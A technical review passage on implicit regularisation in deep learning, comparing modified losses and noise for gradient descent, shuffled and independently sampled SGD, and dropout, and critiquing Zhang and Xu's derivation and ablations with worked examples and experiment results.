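The middle term is the correction for GD. The last one, the disagreement term, is large where the batches pull the weights in different directions. Averaged over random ways of dividing the data, it equals

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4B}\cdot\frac{n-B}{n-1}\,\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the mean squared distance between the gradient on a single example and the full gradient. For small batches the term depends on $\varepsilon/B$, which fits a known rule of thumb that the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size. At $B=n$ it vanishes. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the same pair of modified losses and extends the analysis to data whose examples are linked in a network.

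At an interpolating solution, the gradient is zero on every example, so the disagreement term vanishes as well.

### Why the sampling scheme matters

Take two batches with $C_1=x^2$ and $C_2=0$, so that $R_S=x^2/2$, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$. A step on the first batch multiplies $x$ by 0.8, and a step on the second leaves it unchanged. A shuffled epoch uses each batch once, so it multiplies $x$ by 0.8 in either order. Two GD steps multiply $x$ by $0.9^2=0.81$.

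If each step instead draws one of the two batches independently, the factor after two steps is 0.64 with probability ¼, 0.8 with probability ½, and 1 with probability ¼. The average is 0.81, the same as for GD.

The modified losses account for the difference. For shuffled SGD, the modified loss is $0.55x^2$, including $0.025x^2$ from the disagreement term, and gradient flow on this loss predicts a factor of 0.803. Without the disagreement term, the loss is $0.525x^2$ and the predicted factor is 0.811.

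With independent draws, the curvature of one batch is unrelated to the gradient of another, so the average of $H_j\nabla C_i$ is the product of the two averages, as in GD. This removes the disagreement term from the mean path, which matches that of GD to second order in $\varepsilon$ but can differ from it at third order. A shuffled epoch never uses the same batch twice, which makes the batches dependent, so the term remains. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) notes the same contrast, that reshuffling biases the sum of an epoch's gradients and independent sampling does not.

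Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, analyses shuffled SGD without assuming that curvature is small compared with $1/(K\varepsilon)$. He finds that, on average, a shuffled epoch differs from the same number of GD steps by one additional step that reduces the disagreement between gradients. This step is at full strength along flat directions of the loss and mostly weak along steep ones. When all curvatures are small, it reduces to the result of Smith and colleagues. In general, though, he could not write the effect as gradient flow on a modified loss.

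Both results describe an average over shuffles. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derive a modified loss for a specific sequence of batches. Its extra term lowers the loss when the gradient on each batch agrees with the gradients on the batches before it. However, this loss depends on the weights at the start of the sequence, so it has to be rebuilt for every new sequence.

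### Does the correction explain why SGD generalises?

If the correction causes the benefit of large learning rates, then adding it directly to the loss should give the same benefit at a small learning rate. In a first test, Barrett and Dherin added the squared gradient to the loss of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy rose by more than 12%. They also found that networks trained on MNIST with larger learning rates reached flatter solutions, as measured by the slope of the loss after they added random noise to every weight. This result is only a correlation, because the learning rate affects much else besides the correction.

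In a more precise test, Smith and colleagues trained a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 for 6,400 epochs, and replaced the factor $\varepsilon$ in the correction with an adjustable coefficient $\lambda$. At a small fixed learning rate of $2^{-9}$, the best $\lambda$ was $2^{-6}$, which was also the best learning rate without the added term, as the theory predicts. Without the term, the learning rate that gave the highest test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the highest training accuracy, but with it the two rates were the same.

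Their other experiment tests the rival explanation that SGD generalises because of the random scatter of its steps. They took $r$ small steps in a row on each batch before moving to the next. In the limit of small steps, this has the same scatter as one step $r$ times as long, but its correction is $r$ times weaker. With the learning rate tuned for each $r$, test accuracy fell from 93.5% at $r=1$ to 88.8% at $r=16$. This is good evidence that scatter is not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence for the correction, because any other effect that needs long individual steps would also fade as $r$ grows.

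Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, asked whether GD without any minibatch noise can match SGD. Their SGD baseline for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 95.70%, and full-batch GD with the same settings reached 75.42%. Most of this gap had nothing to do with the correction:

- Ten times as many steps and a gentler learning-rate schedule raised GD to 87.36%.
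- Clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, raised it to 93.85%.
- A penalty on the squared gradients of fixed blocks of 128 images, together with a doubled learning rate, raised it to 95.54%. With blocks of 32 images, it reached 95.68%.

The penalty therefore accounts for less than 2 of the 20 percentage points, although these are the last and probably the hardest to gain. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy.

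Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the theory. SGD reached 95.70% with both shuffled and independently drawn batches, although only shuffling puts the disagreement term into the mean path. Perhaps the scatter of independent draws regularises in another way. Beneventano similarly argues that the two kinds of SGD may reach equally good solutions for different reasons. When he started a small ReLU network from a poor local minimum, both escaped to a global minimum, and shuffled SGD did so faster and with smaller oscillations. The tie at 95.70% could also mean that the disagreement term matters little on that task.

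Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, repeated the test on four image data sets. They trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and of 5,120, then added the average squared gradient over blocks of 128 to the large-batch loss as a penalty. A variant of this penalty uses labels drawn from the network's own predictions instead of the true ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

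| Data set | Small batches | Large batches | Large, with penalty | Large, with variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33 | 90.00 | 91.98 | 91.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01 | 66.45 | 70.22 | 71.19 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.64 | 27.71 | 37.78 | 40.25 |
| SVHN | 93.69 | 90.37 | 92.77 | 93.72 |

The penalty recovers most of the accuracy lost with large batches on all four data sets. When Novack and colleagues enlarged the blocks to 2,560 images, most of the benefit disappeared, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 64.23%, lower than without a penalty. This fits the theory, because the gradients of large blocks differ little from one another, which leaves little difference to penalise.

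Two results fit the theory less well. On three of the four data sets, the variant did better than the penalty the theory prescribes. The theory also sets the penalty's strength at a quarter of the small-batch learning rate, but Novack and colleagues tuned the strength instead. Their best value for the ResNet-18 was 0.01, against a predicted 0.025, and for another network, VGG-11, it was 0.5, about 13 times the prediction.

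They also found that a network can match SGD on CIFAR-10 without reproducing its gradients. Rescaling each large-batch gradient to the length of a small-batch gradient gave 92.16% accuracy, almost the same as SGD, although the sizes of the small-block gradients during training looked quite different from those under SGD. On CIFAR-100 the same method reached only 68.4%, against 71.21% for SGD. They warn against drawing conclusions from CIFAR-10 alone, and the main tests by Smith and colleagues and by Geiping and colleagues used only that data set.

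### Where the analysis breaks down

The derivation drops all terms beyond second order. A quadratic loss $Sx^2/2$ shows when this is safe. GD multiplies $x$ by $1-\varepsilon S$ at each step, and the flow that matches it exactly shrinks $x$ at the rate

$$-\frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon S)}{\varepsilon}=S\Bigl(1+\frac{\varepsilon S}{2}+\frac{(\varepsilon S)^2}{3}+\cdots\Bigr).$$

The modified loss keeps the first two terms in the bracket. At $\varepsilon S=0.1$ the next term is only 0.003. At $\varepsilon S=1$ the series diverges, because GD reaches the minimum in one step. Above $\varepsilon S=1$ GD jumps over the minimum, which no gradient flow in one dimension can do, and above $\varepsilon S=2$ the jumps grow without limit.

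Neural networks reach this range in ordinary training. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how, under full-batch GD, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) typically rises until it reaches $2/\varepsilon$. The weights then start to oscillate along the steepest direction, and this oscillation drives the sharpness back down. For the rest of training the sharpness hovers near $2/\varepsilon$, a regime known as the edge of stability.

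Cohen and colleagues tested Barrett and Dherin's modified flow. It improved slightly on plain gradient flow before this regime but failed within it, where most of the gap between GD and gradient flow arises. Barrett and Dherin had expected their analysis to cover much of the range of learning rates used in practice. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a flow that follows the average of the oscillating path. It predicts long training runs accurately, but only for full-batch training, and they leave SGD as an open question.

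SGD has a version of this regime. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, find that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, settles at $2/\varepsilon$. The sharpness of the full loss is generally lower, which would explain why small batches and large learning rates favour flat solutions, as measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. This explanation doesn't need the learning-rate correction.

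For SGD the requirement on the learning rate is stricter still, because the expansion covers a whole epoch and needs $K\varepsilon$ to be small. Beneventano found that commonly used settings give $K\varepsilon$ values from 9.4 to 190 on MNIST and from 4.7 to 470 on ImageNet. Among his examples, only a CIFAR-100 run with batches of 4,096 stayed well below 1. Smith and colleagues call this assumption extreme, and their experiments violate it. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, their best learning rate for batches of 32 gives $K\varepsilon\approx24$. The agreement they found between the best $\lambda$ and the best learning rate is therefore an empirical result that the derivation doesn't guarantee.

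The analysis also assumes that the loss has derivatives of every order near the current weights. The loss of a ReLU network has corners where these derivatives don't exist, and a long step can cross many of them.

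## Putting dropout through the same analysis as SGD

Zhang and Xu apply backward error analysis to full-batch GD with dropout on the last hidden layer. They conclude that the average path of the weights stays close to the gradient flow of a modified loss with three parts:

$$R_S+R_1+R_2,\qquad R_2(\theta)=\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\bigl\|\nabla R_S^{\mathrm{drop}}(\theta;\delta)\bigr\|^2.$$

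The first two parts make up the average dropout loss $L$, and $R_2$ takes the place of the learning-rate correction. The paper's argument that dropout differs from SGD depends on $R_1$, which is correct. $R_2$ is too large because it includes a term that does not belong in the average path.

### The error in $R_2$

Zhang and Xu's proof holds one mask $\delta$ fixed. A dropout step is then an ordinary GD step on the loss $R_S^{\mathrm{drop}}(\theta;\delta)$, and the modified loss for GD applies to it:

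$$R_S^{\mathrm{drop}}(\theta;\delta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\bigl\|\nabla R_S^{\mathrm{drop}}(\theta;\delta)\bigr\|^2.$$

They average this expression over masks only at the end, which gives $L+R_2$. But following the flow of an averaged loss gives a different result from following the flow for each mask and averaging the endpoints. This is because the second-order term of a flow contains the Hessian times the gradient, and the average of that product over masks differs from the product of the averages.

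Two steps with fresh masks $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ show what the average path really contains. Write $g(\theta;\delta)$ for the dropout gradient and $H(\theta;\delta)$ for the Hessian of the dropout loss. Expanding around the starting point $\theta_0$ gives

$$\theta_2=\theta_0-\varepsilon\bigl[g(\theta_0;\delta_1)+g(\theta_0;\delta_2)\bigr]+\varepsilon^2H(\theta_0;\delta_2)\,g(\theta_0;\delta_1)+O(\varepsilon^3).$$

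The two masks are independent, so the average of the last product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\theta_2=\theta_0-2\varepsilon\nabla L+\varepsilon^2\,\nabla^2L\,\nabla L+O(\varepsilon^3).$$

Two GD steps on $L$ give the same expression. The modified loss for the average path is therefore $L+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$.

Like the correction for shuffled SGD, $R_2$ splits into a part from the mean gradient and a part from the noise:

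$$R_2=\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the mask noise, and its trace is the noise's mean squared length. The first term is the true correction, and the second is the surplus.

A network with a single weight shows the size of the error. Let the prediction be $\delta a$, with target 1 and $p=0.5$, so that dropout either doubles the weight $a$ or removes it. Then $L=(a-\tfrac12)^2+\tfrac14$. A step that keeps the unit multiplies the distance between $a$ and $\tfrac12$ by $1-4\varepsilon$, and a step that drops it leaves that distance unchanged. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the two factors are 0.8 and 1, as in the two-batch example for SGD, with an average of 0.9.

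| After ten steps at $\varepsilon=0.05$ | Share of the initial distance that remains |
|---|---|
| Dropout, averaged over masks | 0.349 |
| Gradient flow of $L$ | 0.368 |
| Gradient flow of $L+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ | 0.350 |
| Gradient flow of $L+R_2$ | 0.333 |

In this example, using $R_2$ is almost as inaccurate as using no correction at all.

$R_2$ would be the right correction if dropout worked like shuffled SGD. At $p=0.5$ all $2^m$ masks are equally likely. If training used every mask once, in random order, before repeating any, the derivation by Smith and colleagues would apply with masks in place of batches and give exactly $L+R_2$. But dropout draws its masks independently, so it lacks the surplus term for the same reason that independently sampled SGD lacks the disagreement term.

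The error doesn't affect $R_1$, but it matters for experiments that add $R_2$ to the loss by hand. Such a loss pushes the weights directly towards regions with little mask noise, which the average dropout step doesn't do.

### Mask noise as diffusion

In their later paper with Li and Luo, Zhang and Xu treat the noise separately from the average path. Zhang and colleagues approximate dropout training by a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous path with random motion added:

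$$d\Theta_t=-\nabla\Bigl(L+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2\Bigr)dt+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Sigma^{1/2}\,dW_t.$$

$W_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and step $k$ of training corresponds to time $t=k\varepsilon$. The first term, the drift, contains the same correction as the two-step calculation. The covariance $\Sigma$ appears only in the second term, the diffusion, which scatters individual runs.

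Zhang and colleagues also give $\Sigma$ explicitly for a two-layer network. For the weights of a single unit $k$, their expression simplifies to

$$\Sigma_{kk}=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\nabla_kL\,\nabla_kL^\top+\frac{1-p}{p^2}\sum_{r\neq k}v_{kr}v_{kr}^\top,\qquad v_{kr}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_{ir}\,\nabla_kc_{ik},$$

where $c_{ir}$ is the contribution of unit $r$ on example $i$, and $\nabla_k$ is the gradient with respect to the weights of unit $k$. The first part arises because dropping unit $k$ switches off its whole gradient, and it vanishes at a minimum of $L$. The second part arises because dropping the other units changes the error that unit $k$ responds to. It usually remains at a minimum of $L$, so mask noise doesn't die out when training settles.

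The theorem behind the equation covers two-layer networks with squared error, trained by full-batch GD with one mask per step. The activation function must have six continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU. The second, fourth and sixth moments of the weights must stay bounded. The time horizon $T$ is fixed, so the theorem covers about $T/\varepsilon$ steps, and the moment bounds can grow exponentially with $T$.

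The approximation holds in distribution. For any bounded function of the weights with enough bounded derivatives, the average over dropout runs differs from the average over solutions of the equation by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. Without the correction in the drift, the bound is a constant times $\varepsilon$. Neither version of the equation reproduces an individual dropout run, since the equation and dropout use different random numbers.

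Zhang and colleagues checked both rates on a network with 40 hidden units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images shrunk to $7\times7$ pixels. They averaged the weights over ten runs of each process, and the gap between the averages shrank at about the predicted rates as the learning rate fell. The gap was smaller at higher keep probabilities, where there is less noise. For deeper networks with dropout in several layers, the drift has no simple formula, so they estimated it by sampling 2,000 masks.

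### What remains as the learning rate goes to zero

For a fixed time $T$, training takes $T/\varepsilon$ steps. The penalty moves the weights by $\varepsilon\nabla R_1$ per step, so its total effect stays the same size as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A learning-rate correction moves them by order $\varepsilon^2$ per step, which adds up to order $\varepsilon$. Mask noise moves them by order $\varepsilon$ per step, but in random directions, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of steps and is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

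At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the penalty, the noise and the correction therefore scale as 1, 0.1 and 0.01, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the network and the data. As $\varepsilon\to0$, dropout follows the gradient flow of $R_S+R_1$, while GD and SGD follow that of $R_S$. Zhang and Xu's contrast is correct in this limit, but the limit does not settle which effect is largest at the learning rates people use, because the constants could easily outweigh a factor of ten.

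*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) treats many kinds of noisy training in one framework, which shows why sampling examples adds no penalty to the average loss while dropout does. Both methods multiply part of the loss calculation by random factors that average 1. SGD multiplies the loss of each example, and the total loss is linear in those factors, so averaging over them returns the original loss. Dropout multiplies the contribution of each unit before the error is squared, so the loss is quadratic in the factors and their variance adds a penalty to the average.

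A variant of dropout in linear regression confirms this explanation. *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) studies a simplified version that computes the gradient of the full model and then masks the update, so the mask enters only once. When the least-squares solution is unique and the learning rate is small enough, this version converges to it, with no penalty or leftover noise. Ordinary dropout removes features before computing the error, and its average converges to the penalised solution.

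Dropout's penalty keeps its full strength as the learning rate goes to zero, and Shalova and colleagues show that the same is true when random noise is added to the weights before each gradient computation. In that case the penalty is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. Taking the learning rate to zero separates noise that changes the average loss from noise that doesn't, but it can't show that dropout's particular penalty is a good one.

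### Interpolating solutions and time scales

Under squared error, every minibatch gradient is zero at an interpolating solution, so SGD stops there. Dropout keeps updating the weights, because a network that fits the data with all its units generally fails to fit them when some units are missing.

Take the earlier example of a single input with target 1 and two units, and treat their contributions $c_1$ and $c_2$ as the trainable weights. Start at the exact fit $(1,0)$. GD and SGD stay there for ever. Under dropout, the average difference $c_1-c_2$ shrinks by the factor

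$$1-\varepsilon\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

at every step. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100 steps at $p=0.5$, and after 900 steps at $p=0.9$. The sum $c_1+c_2$ settles faster, but below the target, because the penalty shrinks predictions.

Shalova and colleagues prove a general version of this. They study noisy training near the set of interpolating solutions and show that the number of steps needed to move a noticeable distance along that set depends on how the noise enters the loss. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random factors or shifts.

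| Noise | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Dropout, $\sigma^2=(1-p)/p$ | about $1/(\varepsilon\sigma^2)$ |
| Label noise (random shifts of the targets at every step) | about $1/(\varepsilon^2\sigma^2)$ |
| Minibatch noise | more than $1/(\varepsilon^2\sigma^2)$ |

With dropout, the weights move along the set in the direction that lowers the penalty. The theorem assumes that the learning rate and the drop rate both go to zero, that the set is smooth, and that training starts near it. Because the drop rate goes to zero, the weights stay on the set in the limit. At an ordinary keep probability, they settle at a minimum of $L$ slightly off the set, as in the two-unit example. For dropout in several layers, the result covers only Gaussian factors, which never remove a unit entirely.

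Combining dropout with minibatches gives the same limit as dropout alone, because the average loss is linear in the minibatch sampling factors and they therefore add nothing to the penalty. So, at least in this limit, SGD with dropout keeps the full penalty $R_1$, and SGD without dropout has no corresponding penalty.

With minibatch noise, learning-rate corrections have little time to affect the weights. At learning rate $\varepsilon$, a correction moves the weights by order $\varepsilon^2$ per step, so it needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to move them a distance that doesn't shrink with $\varepsilon$. Reaching an interpolating solution takes only about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, up to a factor that depends on how exact the fit has to be, and the correction then vanishes along with the gradients.

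Shalova and colleagues conclude that SGD needs some additional source of noise to regularise on these time scales. This conclusion covers only what happens after the network fits the data, not how SGD reached that solution. They also analyse a version of SGD that includes each example in a minibatch independently, so the batch size varies from step to step.

SGD also doesn't stop if the network can't fit every example, for instance because two identical inputs have different targets. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on an example shrinks as the network becomes more confident but never reaches zero at finite weights. In both cases minibatch noise persists, and SGD can keep moving for far longer than $1/\varepsilon$ steps.

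### What the average path hides

A trained network comes from a single run, which can end far from the average. In the one-weight example, the average remaining distance after ten steps is 0.349, with a standard deviation of 0.126 between runs. The learning-rate correction shifts the average by only about 0.02.

Theorists understand this scatter best in linear regression. Clara and colleagues analyse full-batch GD with dropout on the input features at a fixed learning rate. The average over runs converges exponentially to the solution with the dropout penalty, which supports the usual claim that dropout is a form of ridge regression. However, individual runs never settle if every feature is correlated with at least one other and the least-squares solution is unique. The covariance of the weights then stays above that of the penalised solution by at least an amount proportional to the learning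 rate. If the features are uncorrelated (strictly, if the columns of the data matrix are orthogonal), the extra noise disappears because every $v_{kr}$ in the formula for $\Sigma_{kk}$ is zero.

The two-unit example has correlated features, and its noise persists at the minimum of $L$, which is at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ for $p=0.5$. With both units present, the prediction there doubles to $\tfrac43$ and the step pushes both weights down. With one unit present, the prediction is $\tfrac23$ and the step pushes that weight up. These pushes cancel on average, but the weights keep moving in each run. For small $\varepsilon$, each weight eventually wanders around $\tfrac13$ with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/18}$, or 0.024 at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

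Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, show that this behaviour is typical. If the learning rate is not too large, the weights converge to a single stationary distribution, whatever their starting point. Under this distribution, the weights are typically at a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the penalised solution, and for small $\varepsilon$ the distribution is close to normal. The result holds even with more features than examples, where plain GD ends at a solution that depends on its starting point. Li and colleagues also show that dropout combined with SGD on one example at a time has a stationary distribution, under a stricter limit on the learning rate.

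The extra scatter is harmful in this setting. Clara and colleagues show that the penalised solution has the smallest variance among estimators that are affine in the targets and have the same mean, and that dropout at a fixed learning rate does not reach that minimum. Averaging the weights over every step of a run removes the excess variance. If mask noise helps neural networks, the benefit must come from something that linear regression lacks, such as a choice between many minima of $L$.

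In a non-linear network, the average weights across training runs can be a poor guide to what individual runs learn. Barrett and Dherin's model, which predicts $abx$, fits a target of 1 at $x=1$ with either $(a,b)=(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. If half the runs reach each solution, the average weights are $(0,0)$, and a network with those weights predicts zero.

Even when all runs stay close together, their spread can change the average path. Each run follows the gradient at its own position, and if the curvature of $L$ varies, the average of these gradients differs from the gradient at the average position. The variance across runs is of order $\varepsilon$, so over a long run this effect is as large as the learning-rate correction. The two-step calculation misses it because both steps start from one point. The stochastic differential equation includes it because it describes the whole distribution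 of runs.

In one special case, this drift reproduces the surplus term of $R_2$. With label noise at an interpolating solution, $\Sigma$ is a constant multiple of the Hessian, and the slow motion that Shalova and colleagues derive is exactly descent on $\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. Dropout's covariance isn't a constant multiple of the Hessian, so the agreement doesn't carry over. Mask noise can still systematically push the parameters towards regions with less noise, but it does so indirectly, over many steps, and by an amount that $R_2$ doesn't give in general.

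Smith and colleagues also restrict their analysis of shuffled SGD to the average path, but this leaves out less than it does for dropout. With independent sampling, the variance of the weights appears at first order in $\varepsilon$, and the shift in their average only at second order. With shuffling, both appear at second order, because the first-order noise cancels within each epoch. Smith and colleagues describe a schedule under which a single run follows their modified loss to second order, with one epoch through the batches in some order and the next in reverse. Standard dropout has no such cancellation, because later masks aren't chosen to compensate for earlier ones.

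### One mask for all the data or one per example

Averaging reduces mask noise, as it does minibatch noise. Standard software draws a separate mask for each example, so it usually produces less noise than the single shared mask assumed in the theory, with the same penalty.

Suppose the data set in the two-unit example contains 100 copies of its single point. With one shared mask, every copy gives the same gradient, so the standard deviation of each weight at $\varepsilon=0.01$ stays at 0.024. With separate masks, each step averages 100 independent gradients, and the standard deviation falls to 0.0024. The weights fluctuate around $\tfrac13$ in both cases. In real data, the same mask affects each example's gradient differently, so the reduction is usually smaller. If the effects of a shared mask cancel across examples, separate masks can even add noise.

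The explicit formula for $\Sigma$ applies to a shared mask, so it will usually overstate the noise in a network trained with a standard dropout layer, which uses separate masks. The formula also doesn't show that larger batches reduce both mask noise and minibatch noise when masks are separate, but don't reduce the noise from a shared mask.

This table compares the four methods under squared error. The dropout row assumes full-batch GD with a fresh mask at every step. The corrections come from the expansions over a few steps or one epoch, and the scatter is the variation between runs from the same starting weights over a fixed time.

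| Method | Loss followed as $\varepsilon\to0$ | Correction to the average path | Scatter between runs | At an interpolating solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | $R_S$ | $\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla R_S\rVert^2$ | None | Stops |
| Shuffled SGD | $R_S$ | $\frac{\varepsilon}{4K}\sum_j\lVert\nabla C_j\rVert^2$ | Smaller than order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | Stops |
| Independently sampled SGD | $R_S$ | $\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla R_S\rVert^2$ | Order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | Stops |
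| Dropout | $R_S+R_1$ | $\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla(R_S+R_1)\rVert^2$ | Order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | Keeps moving, on average towards lower $R_S+R_1$ |

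## Testing whether the penalty alone reproduces dropout

As the learning rate goes to zero, dropout follows the gradient flow of $R_S+R_1$. The most direct way to test whether this also describes training at ordinary learning rates is to train a network without dropout on $R_S+R_1$, using plain GD, and compare it with a network trained with dropout. The keep probability fixes the strength of the penalty $R_1$, so there is nothing to tune.

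The test is cleanest for squared error with dropout on the last hidden layer, where the formula for $R_1$ is exact. Dropout and training with the penalty then have the same average step and the same learning-rate correction. They differ only in dropout's mask noise, so the test measures whether that noise matters. It can matter even when the averages agree. In the linear regression studied by Clara and colleagues, individual dropout runs keep scattering around the penalised solution.

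### A thousand handwritten digits

Zhang and Xu ran the test on the first 1,000 images of MNIST. Their network had 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs, with dropout on the hidden layer. They trained it by full-batch GD at a learning rate of 0.005 and repeated the comparison at several drop rates. The penalised runs had no dropout layer, so the drop rate only set the coefficient of $R_1$.

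Training on $R_S$ alone gave a test accuracy of 79%. Dropout and the penalty both gave more than 88%, and their accuracies stayed close at every drop rate. Zhang and Xu also compared the final values of $R_S$ and $R_1$, which can both be computed from a dropout network's weights with all its units restored. These values were almost the same for dropout and the penalty. This is better evidence that the penalty reproduces dropout than the similar accuracies are, since many quite different networks could score 88%.

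The 79% baseline may be unreliable. Zhang and Xu don't give the initial weights or the number of steps for this experiment, or mention repeated runs. In other experiments in the paper, they deliberately start from large weights, because a network trained without dropout then stays close to its initial weights. If they did the same here, the baseline would be unusually weak, and almost any sensible regulariser could have produced a large gain.

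The set-up also kept the mask noise low. The learning rate was small, and with a standard dropout layer each full-batch step would have averaged the noise over 1,000 separate masks. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty is enough when there is little noise, but doesn't test whether it is enough when there is a lot.

### The four-loss ablation

Zhang and Xu then tried to separate the effect of the penalty from that of $R_2$, their version of the learning-rate correction. They trained the same network on the same 1,000 images with four altered losses, at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.005, and compared the results with plain GD and ordinary dropout. Two of the losses add a term to $R_S$, and the other two subtract a term from the dropout loss. Where $R_2$ appears, they estimate it at each step from a single random mask, $\tilde R_2=\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\|\nabla R_S^{\mathrm{drop}}(\theta;\delta)\|^2$.

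Training with $R_S+R_1$ and training with dropout after subtracting $R_2$ both test whether the penalty $R_1$ explains dropout's effect. If it does, both should do as well as dropout. If $R_2$ explains the effect instead, then $R_S+R_2$ and dropout with $R_1$ subtracted should do as well.

The results favoured the penalty. At both learning rates, the two losses that contain it reached almost the same test accuracy as dropout. The two that leave it out did only marginally better than plain GD. (Zhang and Xu also compare the flatness of the four solutions, which is a separate question.)

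However, two of the four losses don't isolate what they are meant to. On average, GD on a loss that changes randomly at each step follows the flow of the mean loss plus $\frac{\varepsilon}{4}$ times the squared gradient of that mean. The third column of the table shows the result for each loss, where $\Sigma$ is again the covariance of the mask noise.

| Training loss | Intended to isolate | What the average path follows over a few steps | Mask noise |
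|---|---|---|---|
| $R_S+R_1$ | The penalty | $L+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ | None |
| $R_S+\tilde R_2$ | $R_2$ | $R_S+R_2+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla R_S\rVert^2$ | Very weak |
| Dropout loss $-\,\tilde R_2$ | The penalty | $L-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ | Full |
| Dropout loss $-\,R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_S+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla R_S\rVert^2$ | Full |

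The first row has the same average path as real dropout. The third row subtracts too much because $R_2$ contains the extra term $\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, so its loss pulls the weights slightly towards regions with more mask noise.

In the last row, $R_1$ is gone, so the average path is the same as that of plain GD and only dropout's mask noise remains. This run therefore tests the noise, although Zhang and Xu read it as a test of $R_2$. The small gain they found means that the noise contributed little on this network, with this much data and at these learning rates. Wei and colleagues designed their experiments to measure that contribution directly.

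The comparison is also lopsided in a way the table doesn't show. The factor $\varepsilon/4$ in $R_2$ is 0.0125 at the larger learning rate, 0.05, and 0.00125 at the smaller one, while the factor $\frac{1-p}{2p}$ in the penalty is 0.5 at $p=0.5$. The two factors multiply different quantities, so their ratio doesn't determine which term is stronger. But the experiment doesn't show that 0.05 is close to the learning rate at which $R_2$ helps most. A fairer comparison would give $R_2$ its own coefficient and tune it.

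### The check on $R_2$

Zhang and Xu do tune such a coefficient in another experiment, although for a different purpose. They trained VGG-9, a small convolutional network, on the first 1,000 images of CIFAR-10 by full-batch GD, with a drop rate of 0.5 after each pooling layer. One set of runs used ordinary dropout at a range of learning rates $\varepsilon$. The other fixed the learning rate at 0.005 and added

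$$\frac{\lambda}{4}\bigl\|\nabla R_S^{\mathrm{drop}}(\theta;\delta)\bigr\|^2$$

to the dropout loss, with a range of values for $\lambda$. If long steps help because they bring in $R_2$, the best $\lambda$ should match the best $\varepsilon$. The two nearly coincided.

For each trained network, they also averaged over 3,000 masks and divided the mean dropout loss by the mean squared length of its gradient. Runs with equal $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ gave similar ratios. This comparison is more demanding because it covers the whole range of settings, not just the location of one peak.

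The peaks also coincided for SGD on full data sets, both in VGG-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 and in a four-layer network of width 4,096 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with batches of 64.

These checks support the general idea that a long step acts like a penalty on the gradient, but they are weak evidence about dropout in particular. Smith and colleagues had already found the same match for the correction that comes from minibatches, so the SGD runs might have shown it even if the masks had no effect. The checks also can't settle whether the surplus term belongs in $R_2$. The added penalty includes that term, while ordinary dropout at a larger $\varepsilon$ has more scatter instead, and comparing two peaks in test accuracy is too imprecise to distinguish these effects. Because every run used dropout, $R_1$ was always present, so the relative sizes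 of $R_1$ and $R_2$ remain untested on this network.

### Deterministic dropout in Transformers

A replacement for dropout that works on 1,000 digits would be more useful if it also worked on the architectures people now train, such as Transformers. In a Transformer, each token (a patch of an image, say) produces three vectors, called its query, key and value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value the first token takes in. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Agrawal and colleagues wrote penalties for dropout on the queries, keys, values and feed-forward layers, and trained Transformers with these penalties in place of random masks.

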